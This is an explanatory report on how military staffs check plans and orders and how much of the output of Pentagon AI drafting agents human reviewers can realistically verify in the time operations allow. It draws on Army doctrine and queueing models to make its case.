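# Human review of military staff work produced by AI agents

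## What is military staff work, and what do AI agents now do in it?

A military staff is the group of officers, enlisted soldiers and civilians who gather information for a commander, work out what the force could do next, and write down the commander's decisions so that subordinate units can carry them out. Staff work consists of the plans, orders, estimates and assessments they prepare. Since December 2025 the United States has given its armed forces AI systems that draft such documents, and officials name human review as the safeguard against mistakes in them. The protection this gives depends on whether people can review the drafts properly in the time that operations allow.

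### Who sits on a staff

Military staffs exist because large armies became too complicated for one person to run. According to The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022), the logistics of moving huge armies across continents confounded their leaders, who also came to need expert advisers on engineering and artillery. Modern staffs descend from those advisers.

In a US Army headquarters commanded by a general, the main staff sections are labeled with a G and a number: G-1 handles personnel, G-2 intelligence, G-3 operations, G-4 logistics, G-5 plans and G-6 communications. A chief of staff directs them. The headquarters also has specialists such as the engineer coordinator and the air liaison officer. The commander has a personal staff as well, which, according to ARSOF History, the history site of the Army's special operations forces, includes the chaplain, the surgeon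 and the military lawyer.

Few people in an Army division headquarters plan full time. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) describes division staffs in the Army's large command-post exercises, which Harrell observes as a trainer. Some divisions have more than 580 authorized headquarters posts, but the Army authorizes only nine people for the plans cell, which looks furthest ahead, and five for the future operations cell, which prepares the next fight while a third cell runs the current one. The future operations cell has to borrow experts from other sections, and Harrell reports that this arrangement does not work in exercises. The people who know a whole plan well enough to judge it are therefore a small fraction of the headquarters.

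### What a staff produces

The basic product is the running estimate, each section's continuously updated judgement of whether the current operation is going as the commander intends and whether the force can support what comes next. It holds facts, assumptions, the location and strength of friendly units, enemy activities and capabilities, and the section's conclusions and recommendations. In Small Wars Journal's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025), Harrell and three colleagues complain that staffs hand commanders raw numbers when commanders need conclusions. They compare an estimate to a sum. If the facts are two, four and three, the staff should brief nine, but be ready to show the working so that others can verify it. This is sensible when a commander is short of time, but it means that the figures most in need of checking are often not on the slide.

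The intelligence section adds an assessment of where the enemy is, what it can do and what it will probably do next. Planners use all of this to develop courses of action, which are alternative ways of carrying out the mission. Once the commander has chosen one, the staff writes an operations order, which tells subordinate units what to do, when, where and why. The body of the order is fairly short. Annexes give the detail on subjects such as intelligence, artillery and supply, and much of what can be wrong in an order is in their tables of times, places and quantities. A warning order gives units early notice of a coming task, and a fragmentary order changes an order already in force. Divisions in combat issue fragmentary orders daily, so their staffs produce a steady series of orders rather than a single finished plan.

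### From mission to order in seven steps

The US Army uses the military decision-making process to get from a mission to an order. The process is now set out in the field manual *Planning and Orders Production*, which the Army introduced in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. The seven steps of the process date back to at least 1997, when they appeared on the cover of the Army manual *Staff Organization and Operations*.

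1. Receipt of mission. The order arrives from the higher headquarters. The staff collects maps and running estimates and divides up the time it has.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the task demands, what it knows and what it has to assume: the width of the river, the enemy guns within range, the bridging equipment at hand.
3. Course of action development. Planners sketch different ways to cross, perhaps one at a single site and one at two.
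4. Course of action analysis. The staff wargames each option, moving the division and the enemy in turn to find out where units arrive late or run short.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff weighs the options against agreed criteria, such as speed or expected losses.
6. Course of action approval. The commander picks one, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
7. Orders production. The staff writes the order and its annexes and sends them out.

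The staff issues warning orders along the way so that subordinate units can begin their own planning. Each step relies on the one before. If the staff gets the width of a river wrong during mission analysis, the wargame and the bridging annex will both use the wrong width.

Harrell estimates that a properly manned plans cell can complete the whole process in about two days, and considers it unrealistic to do so every day. The future operations cell then divides the day-by-day schedule into smaller blocks, usually of two or four hours, which adds more times and places that somebody could get wrong. But according to the Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*, planning time is often extremely limited, both in operations and at the training centers, and units then often skip steps.

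### Agents, claims and two ways of reviewing

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and sources with little human direction. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), an essay by a military writer who runs dozens of agents as a hobby, describes building one by adding tools, memory and planning loops to a model. While a chatbot answers a question about fuel, an agent with the right access can open the latest unit reports, add up the fuel, look up consumption rates and draft the supply paragraph of an estimate. It can also use the wrong report or misread a unit of measurement, and the finished paragraph will look much the same as a correct one.

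That makes it useful to count the claims in a draft as well as its pages. A claim is a single statement in a staff product that can be true or false, such as a grid reference, a travel time or a unit's strength. Suppose an agent writes that a battalion leaves its assembly area at 0200, drives 30 kilometers to the crossing site at 20 kilometers an hour, and has all its vehicles there by 0330. An officer who checks only whether this makes sense will find nothing to object to, because the sentence is clear, the times are in order, and driving 30 kilometers at that speed takes an hour and a half.

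An officer verifying it measures the route on a map, asks whether 20 kilometers an hour is realistic at night, and counts the vehicles. A hundred vehicles 50 meters apart make a column about five kilometers long, which at that speed takes 15 minutes to pass any point. The first vehicle arrives at 0330 and the last at 0345. If the engineers scheduled their bridge on the assumption that the whole battalion would be there by 0330, their schedule is wrong too.

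Both officers have reviewed the order, but they differ in review depth, meaning how far a reviewer goes with a claim, from reading it for sense to tracing it to its source. Deeper review takes more time. Review bandwidth is the amount of checking that the available reviewers can do in the time available. Four officers with half an hour each have two hours in total, which they can use to read a long order once or to verify a small part of it.

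### GenAI.mil and its agents

The most widely used system is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform for service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. All five of the department's armed services have made it their preferred system since it opened. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that, by his current figures, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, reports a top official's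 figure that is higher than Mazol's total, but both figures mean that more than half the workforce has tried the platform.

On March 10, 2026, the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) unveiled Agent Designer, a tool that lets employees build their own AI agents without writing code (DefenseScoop, 2026). Employees describe the task in ordinary language and can share the resulting agent with their team. The department's announcement, *Launch of Agent Designer*, gives automatic generation of after-action reports as one of its first examples.

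Some of the most popular agents drafted after-action reports and staff estimates, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A Pentagon official quoted in the article counted more than 103,000 agents within five weeks and about 180,000 sessions a week, where a session is one person using one agent once. By June, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office reported that the number of agents was in the hundreds of thousands (CDAO, 2026).

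In April, agents averaged fewer than two sessions a week each, and since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, most of the others must have been barely used. The figures also don't include how many drafts reached a commander or how long anyone spent checking them.

The safeguard in this arrangement is the user. Breaking Defense explains that the emphasis is on "draft" rather than "write" because the user is responsible for reviewing the output before submitting it. Officials also point to the platform's security authorization and to a test team working on how to evaluate the reliability of AI workflows. The authorization covers the handling of unclassified information, so it is not evidence that a supply estimate is correct.

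One story from April shows how officials judge the results. Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon science official, described a team that owed Congress a report but had lost people. He told them to use GenAI.mil. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), the team came back about a week later and called the result its best report in five years. That may well be true, but the team was judging its own work, and Glassman mentioned no independent check of the report's contents. The staff shortage that made the tool attractive also left fewer people to review its output.

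The figures published so far concern unclassified work, which leaves out much of what a headquarters plans in wartime, but Mazol said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, reported that a Pentagon team was already streamlining workflows for two combat units, the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. In October, Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported that an Army Cyber Command task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made up of agents, including network analysts. Agents would fill most of the posts in such a unit, though the team is still a plan and defending networks is a different job from writing orders.

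### Agent Network and other planning systems

Agent Network is aimed more directly at commanders. The Pentagon announced it in June 2026 as a joint effort of its Chief Digital and AI Office and the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. In the Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". According to the release, the system does not select or strike targets on its own, and "commanders remain in charge of every decision". Perez, a reporter for the technology outlet MeriTalk, writes that the agents will recommend courses of action while humans keep "supervisory roles", and that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting.

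The release is a statement of intent that describes rigorous testing as still to come. It gives a speed for producing options but not for examining them. Tucker (2026) noted in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that concerns persisted about the power and governance of such agents.

An earlier project, Thunderforge, comes closest to automating the seven steps. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes it as a prototype by Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, with the Indo-Pacific and European commands as first users. Its makers designed it to draft operations plans and orders and to wargame courses of action automatically, with human oversight built in. Drinkall separates such systems from those that only help a commander see the situation, because a system that proposes courses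 of action also shapes the choice. This complicates review, because a reviewer who carefully checks three options may find a false claim in any of them but may still miss a better fourth option that the system never proposed.

Other countries are moving in the same direction, though Drinkall found the most extensive public evidence in the United States. He notes that the United Kingdom has tried out training platforms and intelligence tools built on language models, and that China has made AI in military planning a national priority.

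The appeal of all these systems is tempo, the pace at which a force must decide and act relative to events and the enemy. American doctrine has long held that the side that observes, decides and acts faster and more accurately tends to win. Agents speed up drafting, but they don't give the nine people in a plans cell more hours to measure routes and count vehicles. The official promise that commanders remain in charge depends on people like them noticing when a draft is wrong.

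## How do staffs check their own work, and what do those checks assume?

A draft order passes through a series of checks before it reaches the units that will carry it out. Some are formal events, such as the wargame, while others are closer to habits, such as a section chief reading an annex before it leaves the section. Armies developed all of these checks for human drafters, and they depend on things people do when they write.

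The river crossing is a good test case because the order has the whole battalion there by 0330, but the last vehicle arrives 15 minutes later.

### Checks during planning

When planning starts, the chief of staff or another senior officer decides which annexes the order needs and which section will write each one. According to the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a handbook based on the Army's main planning manuals, the staff's timeline also shows who must deliver each product and to whom.

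The section chief is usually the first reviewer. An experienced logistics chief will notice that the fuel for a tank battalion looks too low, or that a supply point is on the wrong side of the river. This kind of reading catches implausible details. The 0330 arrival is plausible, so the chief will find the mistake only by doing the sum or by asking the captain who wrote it how long the column is. Asking takes almost no effort, and it works because the captain either knows the answer or visibly doesn't. The chief also knows the captain, so if he is good at fuel but careless with movement tables, she can read his movement tables twice.

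Running estimates give a reviewer something to compare the draft with. The Army guide suggests a three-column layout for them and gives the example of a brigade whose 200,000 gallons of fuel will keep it moving for only another 24 hours. The brigade should therefore request 400,000 more gallons and set a limit on its advance in case the fuel does not arrive. A reviewer can check the fuel report and the consumption rate, then judge whether the request follows from them. This exposes stale facts and unsupported conclusions, but only if the section keeps the estimate up to date and understands it, which many sections don't. The Small Wars Journal article by Harrell and colleagues reports that commanders frequently leave meetings without the knowledge they need for a decision, and attributes this mostly to incomplete running estimates.

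When a staff lacks a fact, it can plan on an assumption. Army doctrine allows this only if the assumption is likely to be true and the staff cannot continue planning without it. The staff must also keep trying to replace the assumption with a fact. Suppose a captain assumes that a battalion can move at 20 kilometers an hour at night. If he labels the speed as an assumption, somebody can check it with the unit that used the road the night before, but nobody will if he records it as a fact. The check therefore works only when the drafter knows he is guessing.

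Planners then screen their courses of action. Army doctrine requires each one to be feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable from the others and complete. A crossing that needs three bridges is not feasible if the division has two. Two options that differ only in which battalion goes first are hardly distinguishable. US joint doctrine applies nearly the same test, with "adequate" in place of "suitable". Screening removes bad options, but it doesn't check the figures in a plan, so one with the wrong arrival time can easily pass. It also relies on planners having looked hard for alternatives, since none of the criteria tests whether a better option is missing.

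The wargame is the first check with a good chance of catching the 15 minutes. Staffs commonly limit the ground it covers to belts across the area, one avenue of approach, or a box around a critical place such as a crossing site. If the staff uses a box for the crossing, it doesn't examine anything outside that box. Within it, the officer responsible for movement puts the battalion at the river at 0330, and the engineer can ask whether that means the whole battalion.

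In the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, staff estimates go into the war game and refined estimates come out, so the game also tests each section's figures. This works only if the players know things that are not in the draft. For example, an engineer who has watched a battalion cross a bridge will doubt the draft's arrival time, but an engineer who reads it off the same table as everyone else has no reason to.

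After the wargame, the staff scores the options against weighted criteria. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) contained errors in how to weight those criteria, which the Army corrected in April 2016. The Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced that manual's planning chapters. A commander who sees only the total scores cannot tell whether the method behind them is sound, even if they look precise.

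NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which the United Kingdom also publishes, has a similar sequence. Staffs validate their mission analysis and initial design, analyze and wargame the courses of action, and then validate and compare them. The June edition also builds risk management into every planning stage.

### Checks between headquarters

Once the order is written, the staff compares its parts with one another in a step called orders reconciliation. This catches contradictions, such as an engineer annex that lists the bridge opening at 0330 and a movement annex that lists the last vehicle arriving at 0345. If both annexes give 0330, the staff finds no contradiction, even if that time is wrong.

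Marine Corps University's training lesson *7-40 Crosswalk* explains that the staff next compares its order with those of the higher, adjacent and subordinate commanders before its own commander signs. Harrell recounts how, in June 1944, the US 9th Infantry Division moved forward through the 90th Infantry Division in Normandy to attack across the Douve River. Such a maneuver is safe only if both divisions' orders agree on routes, times and recognition signals. The crosswalk assumes that drafts stay unchanged long enough for someone to compare them, but neighboring headquarters often plan at the same time, so a staff may be checking its order against one that will change an hour later.

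Subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief right after they receive the order. They tell the commander what they think the intent is, what their tasks are and how these fit with what other units are doing. This catches misreadings and passages that failed to convey what the commander meant. A staff can hold a shorter version internally when an order arrives from above. In the U.S. Army's guide, this meeting happens within the first ten minutes and lasts no more than ten, with a minute or two for each section.

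A backbrief comes later, when the subordinates have done some planning and can explain how they intend to carry out the task. By then the battalion commander has counted the vehicles and may well say that the last of them will reach the river at 0345. That helps only if someone at the higher headquarters knows why the order gave 0330. Otherwise, the staff cannot tell whether the battalion has misunderstood the order or found a mistake in it.

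In a rehearsal, leaders go through the operation in sequence, often on a large model of the terrain. When the battalion commander walks to the river on the model and the engineer explains when the bridge opens, everyone can see any mismatch in timing. Rehearsals are the best check on timing between units, but they come last, after subordinates have the order, so a correction requires another fragmentary order. Leaders also usually rehearse only the critical events, so a wrong supply figure for the third day may never come up.

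### Standards for intelligence assessments

An assessment of what the enemy will do next is harder to check than a movement table, because a prediction can't be measured on a map. The fullest American rules for checking one are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) with later amendments. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the standards date from 2007, and the director approved revisions in 2015 and June 2023. The standards apply to the intelligence community, not to every plans cell, but they show what a careful check of an assessment involves.

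The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also has to meet nine standards of analytic tradecraft:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources.
2. Express and explain uncertainty.
3. Separate intelligence information from assumptions and judgements.
4. Analyze alternatives.
5. Show why the analysis matters to the customer.
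6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain whether a judgement has changed since earlier products.
8. Make accurate judgements.
9. Use visual information where it helps.

The rules define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent, so if an analyst calls 20 developments very likely, between 16 and 19 of them should happen. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. When an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. These rules catch overconfidence, hidden assumptions and failure to consider other explanations.

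Most of these checks concern what is visible on the page. The main exception is accuracy, which a reviewer often cannot judge until events have happened. With a human analyst, the visible features are reasonable evidence of the thinking behind them, because it is hard to write a good paragraph on alternatives without having considered any. An agent can produce that paragraph, and the correct probability word, whether or not it has weighed anything. The rule on changed judgements has a similar weakness, because an agent can write a convincing explanation for a change that came only from variation between runs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) lists such variation among the things that testers have to measure in agents.

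A headquarters can test an agent's probability words by recording how often the events the agent calls "very likely" happen. This takes many forecasts and enough time to see their outcomes.

The directive also requires each agency to evaluate its products regularly, and ODNI runs a wider program that reviews selected regions or subjects each year. The findings go to Congress and into training. These reviews are mainly a way to learn from samples of work, and they are too slow to stop a bad assessment before it reaches a commander. The quality of the ratings is also uncertain. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound*, questioned whether the method was efficient and how it treated expertise, and noted that the document describing the scale did not appear to be public.

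### The one-third/two-thirds rule

A staff has limited time for checks before it issues an order. Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters uses no more than a third of the time available before the operation for its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinates. Its share runs from when it receives the order from above to when it issues its own. According to Soldier Systems Daily, a trade site, the rule is meant to protect preparation time.

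The U.S. Army's guide also gives a rule of thumb for dividing up the headquarters' third. Receiving the mission and analyzing it take 30 to 35 percent, and developing courses of action takes 15 to 20 percent. Analysis, comparison and approval take another 30 to 35 percent, which leaves 15 to 20 percent for producing the order. If a division receives its mission 72 hours before the operation and each level below follows the rule, the time works out like this:

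| Headquarters | Time left when its order arrives | Its own third | Share for producing the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 72 hours | 24 hours | 3 h 36 min to 4 h 48 min |
| Brigade | 48 hours | 16 hours | 2 h 24 min to 3 h 12 min |
| Battalion | 32 hours | 10 h 40 min | 1 h 36 min to 2 h 8 min |

These figures are generous because they assume that nobody sleeps, eats or deals with the current fight. The guide suggests setting aside a quarter of the time for contingencies before allocating the rest, which leaves the division 18 hours, about three of them for producing the order. The percentages account for all of the planning time, and none of it is set aside for review. The schedule includes the wargame, but the staff have to check the finished annexes in the same few hours they have to write them.

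Small units have even less time. According to the foreword of *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (Perez, 2025), published by the Center for Army Lessons Learned, Army courses give junior leaders four to eight hours for short planning exercises. In the field, they may have one or two hours to respond to a fragmentary order. A mistake that the division and brigade miss therefore reaches people who have less time to find it.

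Agents could ease this. Three captains from the 101st Airborne Division report in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that their brigade used AI to help produce three orders at Fort Polk. Each took about 23 hours, which was within the brigade's third of the available time. If an agent drafts in 20 minutes what used to take three hours, the staff could spend the time saved on checking. But the commander could instead issue the order early, and subordinates would welcome the extra time. The rule guarantees subordinates a minimum share of the time, but no such minimum exists for review.

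### Which checks still work when an agent drafts

Rehearsals hardly change when an AI agent writes the order. A column is still the same length, and a battalion commander and an engineer who are due to meet at a river still have to get there. Staffs can still use confirmation briefs to find out what subordinates have understood, and a crosswalk to find where two headquarters disagree about a boundary.

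AI may even make reconciliation easier. The Fort Polk captains note that each time a plan is refined, staffs must update timelines, tables and rehearsal materials, and that keeping these consistent takes a lot of effort. They found AI useful for that work. However, if an agent copies the same wrong time into every annex, the annexes will agree with each other and reconciliation will not reveal the error.

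The section chief's review loses more, because she cannot question an agent as usefully as she could a captain. If she asks an agent how long the column is, it answers immediately and fluently, but the answer is newly generated text and may not describe how 0330 got into the draft. A captain would hesitate, or tell her that he had taken the figure from last month's exercise. Her knowledge of the drafter's habits is also less reliable. Richard and colleagues note that an agent that retains memory is not the same system from one week to the next, even when nobody has announced a change.

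Human drafts tend to show where the drafter was struggling. An officer who is unsure of a bridge's capacity may leave a blank, write "to be confirmed" or write an awkward sentence that avoids the problem. Reviewers can use these signs, though doctrine doesn't list them as a control. An agent's prose can be just as smooth when it has made something up. Labeling assumptions can also fail to reveal gaps, since it depends on the drafter recognizing what he doesn't know. A staff can instruct an agent to label its assumptions, and probably should, but the agent will label only those it identifies.

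Some of the most useful checking never appears on a staff's timeline. Suppose a captain writing the movement annex calls an engineer to ask when the bridge will be ready. The engineer asks how many vehicles are coming, and they find that they need another 15 minutes. Both would call this coordination rather than review. An agent can take the bridge time directly from the engineers' file, which is faster but removes the phone call and the check it provided.

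In *Automating the Action Officer* (2026), Canter, a former White House and Pentagon staff officer, lists coordinating across offices among the basic duties of the job. Canter favors automating much of this work, but warns that uneven automation can desynchronize a staff by making teams that depend on one another work at very different speeds. Richard and colleagues make the related point that fielding agents changes who exchanges information with whom and who knows what. Neither Canter nor Richard and colleagues measured how many errors staffs catch through coordination. Canter writes from experience, and Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices without assessing human supervision itself. When people in an office stop calling each other, they lose chances to catch errors, but the size of that loss is unknown.

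Slow drafting also helped because other sections could read the warning order, see the captain's map and object while he spent an afternoon on his annex. For staffs without dedicated planners, the U.S. Army's guide suggests leaving three or four hours between planning steps so that people can keep up with their other duties. Although an agent doesn't need these gaps, the people who have to follow its work still need them.

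The captain also learned the plan by writing it. If a truck blocks the road at 0230, he knows which units can wait and which can't, because he spent hours fitting them together. Doctrine treats this understanding as part of the purpose of planning. The guide's definition of the military decision-making process puts understanding the situation before producing an order. An officer who has only approved a table has less understanding to draw on at a backbrief, and even less when the plan starts to fail. The captains at Fort Polk avoided some of this problem by having people build the courses of action at the map and using AI mostly for drafting and formatting.

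### Who has to validate an agent's draft

On GenAI.mil, whoever runs an agent must review its work, and that person may be a planner with no special knowledge of fuel or bridges. The Fort Polk captains propose more precise rules in their Modern War Institute article. Before brigades adopt AI tools, the captains want them to have named validators for each class of product, a single authoritative source of information and a process for controlling versions. They would also have each unit's standing procedures prohibit AI from writing the commander's intent, or any product that needs a commander's approval, without explicit human validation.

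They think a brigade that adopts AI without such arrangements is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it at all. This is a professional judgement, because they had no brigade of either kind to compare with their own. It is also their personal position, not Army policy. They write that the Army's planning manual "will eventually require" a chapter on AI-enabled staff processes. NATO's June 2026 doctrine has headings for validation and wargaming and a new annex on future planning considerations, but no heading for AI-drafted products.

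With a named validator, subordinates would at least have someone to call with questions again. The planning timeline already shows who is responsible for each product. A staff could add who will check it and the hours that person has for the check.

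## How much of an agent's output can a staff check in the time it has?

Once a staff knows who will check an order and for how long, it can work out how much of the order they will get through. The share is the review time available divided by the review time needed:

coverage = (reviewers × minutes each) / (claims × minutes per claim)

Suppose an agent drafts an order with 600 claims, and tracing each claim to its source takes a reviewer three minutes. Checking them all would take 30 hours. Six reviewers with an hour each could check 120 claims, or 20 percent of the total.

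Suppose also that 2 percent of the claims, or 12, are wrong, and that a reviewer who traces a wrong claim notices the error 80 percent of the time. If the reviewers spread their effort evenly over the order, they will catch about 1.9 errors (12 × 0.2 × 0.8), and the other ten will go out to subordinate units. Starting with the riskiest claims would catch more errors, but the reviewers would still have time to trace only a fifth of the claims.

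These inputs are illustrative and don't come from a real headquarters. Six reviewers is generous, since the Army authorizes only 14 people for a division's plans and future operations cells together. Three minutes per claim may be too short. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check statistical claims in an article, with the data and several AI tools in a panel beside the text. Even with an AI verdict available, participants mainly used charts of the data to check the AI's conclusion. A staff officer may not have the data, and may have to find the source on another network or telephone a unit. If each claim took four minutes, coverage would fall to 15 percent.

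The six reviewers would need five hours to check all 600 claims at three minutes each. A division that receives its mission 72 hours before the operation has less than five hours to produce the whole order. Even if the reviewers checked every claim and caught 80 percent of the errors, they would miss two or three.

### When changes keep arriving

The formula treats an order as a single batch, but a division in combat changes its orders all day. Agents can propose changes as fast as new reports come in, and each change waits for a reviewer.

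If a review takes ten minutes on average, one reviewer can clear six changes an hour. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time between a change arriving and the reviewer clearing it is 1/(6 − a) hours, where a is the average number of changes arriving per hour.

| Changes arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time until cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
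| 4.2 | 70% | 33 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 60 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 100 minutes |
| 6 or more | 100% | No steady state |

Going from three changes an hour to five adds 40 minutes to the delay, and so does going from five to 5.4, because changes arrive irregularly. A reviewer who is busy half the time can catch up after a burst, but one who is busy 90 percent of the time is often still working through one burst when the next begins. If changes keep arriving at six an hour or more, the backlog keeps growing.

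Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, applied the same model to a remote pilot making radio calls for several air taxis. The model assumes that tasks arrive at random, that each takes a random amount of time, that one person does them all and that the queue can grow without limit. The two NASA researchers call these assumptions "quite restrictive". In their simulations, going from four aircraft to 12 raised the average time to complete a call from 20 seconds to 70. The call itself took about 14 seconds in both cases, and the rest of the time was spent waiting.

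They also cite earlier research in which people controlling several aircraft performed worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. For the reviewer in the table, that is 4.2 changes an hour, well below the theoretical limit of six. The threshold may be different for reviewing orders. But the model is probably optimistic, because it assumes that people work equally well however busy they are. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings tested 74 people with simulated unmanned vehicles and found that busier operators took longer to attend to a vehicle that needed it.

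A modest rise in output can nearly double the time that review takes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis of more than two million scientific preprints, in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent. If a reviewer receives four changes an hour, a 24 percent rise increases the average time a change spends in review, including the wait, from 30 minutes to 57. An 89 percent rise brings in more than the six changes an hour that the reviewer can check. Military agents may raise output by much more, since Air Force experiments have produced 6,000 solutions in an hour.

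Software companies already have this problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe propose more than 1,300 code changes a week, and notes that this number doesn't measure how thoroughly anyone reviewed them.

### Delay, shallower review or less output

If an agent produces more than a headquarters can check in time, and the headquarters cannot add reviewers or speed up its checks, it can delay the order, check each claim less thoroughly or ask the agent for less.

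Delays leave the brigades and battalions below with less time to plan. Changes can also become outdated while they wait for approval. If a correction to the bridge's opening time waits 100 minutes, the battalion may already be on the road when the correction arrives.

Shallower review is likely to work less well in practice than in theory. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first with more time, then levels off. If three minutes on a claim gives an 80 percent chance of noticing an error, the same formula gives about 28 percent for 36 seconds. At that speed, the six reviewers could cover all 600 claims and would find 3.3 errors, compared with 1.9 if they traced a fifth of the claims at three minutes each.

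But the formula assumes that checking starts to reveal errors immediately. To trace a claim, a reviewer first has to open the map or find the report, and one who stops after 36 seconds may never reach the source and so only read for sense. Reading for sense may well be the best way to find misspelled place names, but it won't reveal how long the column is.

Even conscientious reviewers may choose to check less. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a review queue in which every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it. As the queue grows, a reviewer who wants to minimize the total loss lets more drafts through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. In one example, as risky drafts become more common, the reviewer goes from checking any draft with more than an 11 percent chance of containing an error to checking only those above 33 percent. These results come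 from a calculation, not from observing reviewers, but they mean that telling people to be diligent may not help if the workload stays the same.

A staff could also check less if it knew that its agent was rarely wrong, but finding this out takes checking too. Lijo gives an example in which an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to deal with if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. To be 95 percent confident that the agent's error rate is below that, a staff would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. It would have to repeat at least some of this work whenever the agent changed.

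Asking for less output improves the order more than delaying it or skimming the draft. If the commander accepts an order with 300 claims and the error rate stays at 2 percent, the same six reviewers can check 40 percent of it. They still catch about 1.9 errors, but the draft contains only six, so about four remain in the issued order instead of ten. The shorter order loses detail, some of which subordinate units need. A staff can probably cut a third course of action or a long background section more safely than the bridge timings.

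### Is checking quicker than drafting?

Much of the case for agents depends on the idea that checking a draft is quicker than writing one. In *Beyond ChatGPT*, a 2023 Breaking Defense article, analysts from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent group that urges the Pentagon to explore AI, said checking takes much less time. The analysts, one of them a former Army officer, accepted that review would slow the process a little but expected significant savings compared with manual staff work. The article gives no measurements.

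The most useful figures come from civilian work. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, compares how long experts need to do a task with how long they need to review a model's version. The experts estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average, while software recorded an average of 109 minutes for a review, about a quarter as long.

AI saves less time when someone has to replace the bad drafts. GPT-5 finished the tasks 90 times faster than the experts, but graders preferred its version to the human one only 39 percent of the time. If an expert reviews every draft and does the task by hand whenever the model's version is judged worse, the process is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. That calculation slightly understates the time saved, since people could often repair a draft instead of starting again. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic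 mistakes.

Newer models need less correction, but review time still limits the speed-up. Lijo calculates that with 109 minutes of review, the speed-up could not exceed about 3.6 times even if no draft needed redoing. A full check could take longer, because graders can judge whether a document is good without tracing every claim in it.

Lijo illustrates the difference with two imaginary analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the original company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, finds it satisfactory and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst appears to have saved far more time but has left both errors in the brief.

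Checking all of an agent's output can cancel out the time it saves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and rated them about as good as their own. Review time did not fall, because the physicians were responsible for the contents and still had to verify everything. The study is tiny, but an officer who has to answer for an order is in a similar position.

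Errors that reviewers miss also take time to fix later. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example of a task that takes an hour by hand. With AI, people spend half an hour reviewing the draft, but in 15 percent of drafts they miss an error that has to be fixed later. This brings the average to 51 minutes per task, so the team's capacity rises by about 18 percent even though drafting takes almost no human time. The occasional long repair also delays the tasks queued behind it. Unless the team is already close to its limit, tasks wait longer on average than they did when people wrote everything themselves.

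In staff work, the analysts' claim holds best for arithmetic and format. A fuel table may take an hour to compile, but an officer who has the inputs can add it up again in a few minutes. Checking that an order has all its annexes takes even less time. Checking is also faster when a claim comes with its evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge AI-generated answers about science articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. People who saw three relevant passages were faster than people who had to search the whole article, and about as accurate. People who saw an AI-written explanation were also faster, but they missed more errors.

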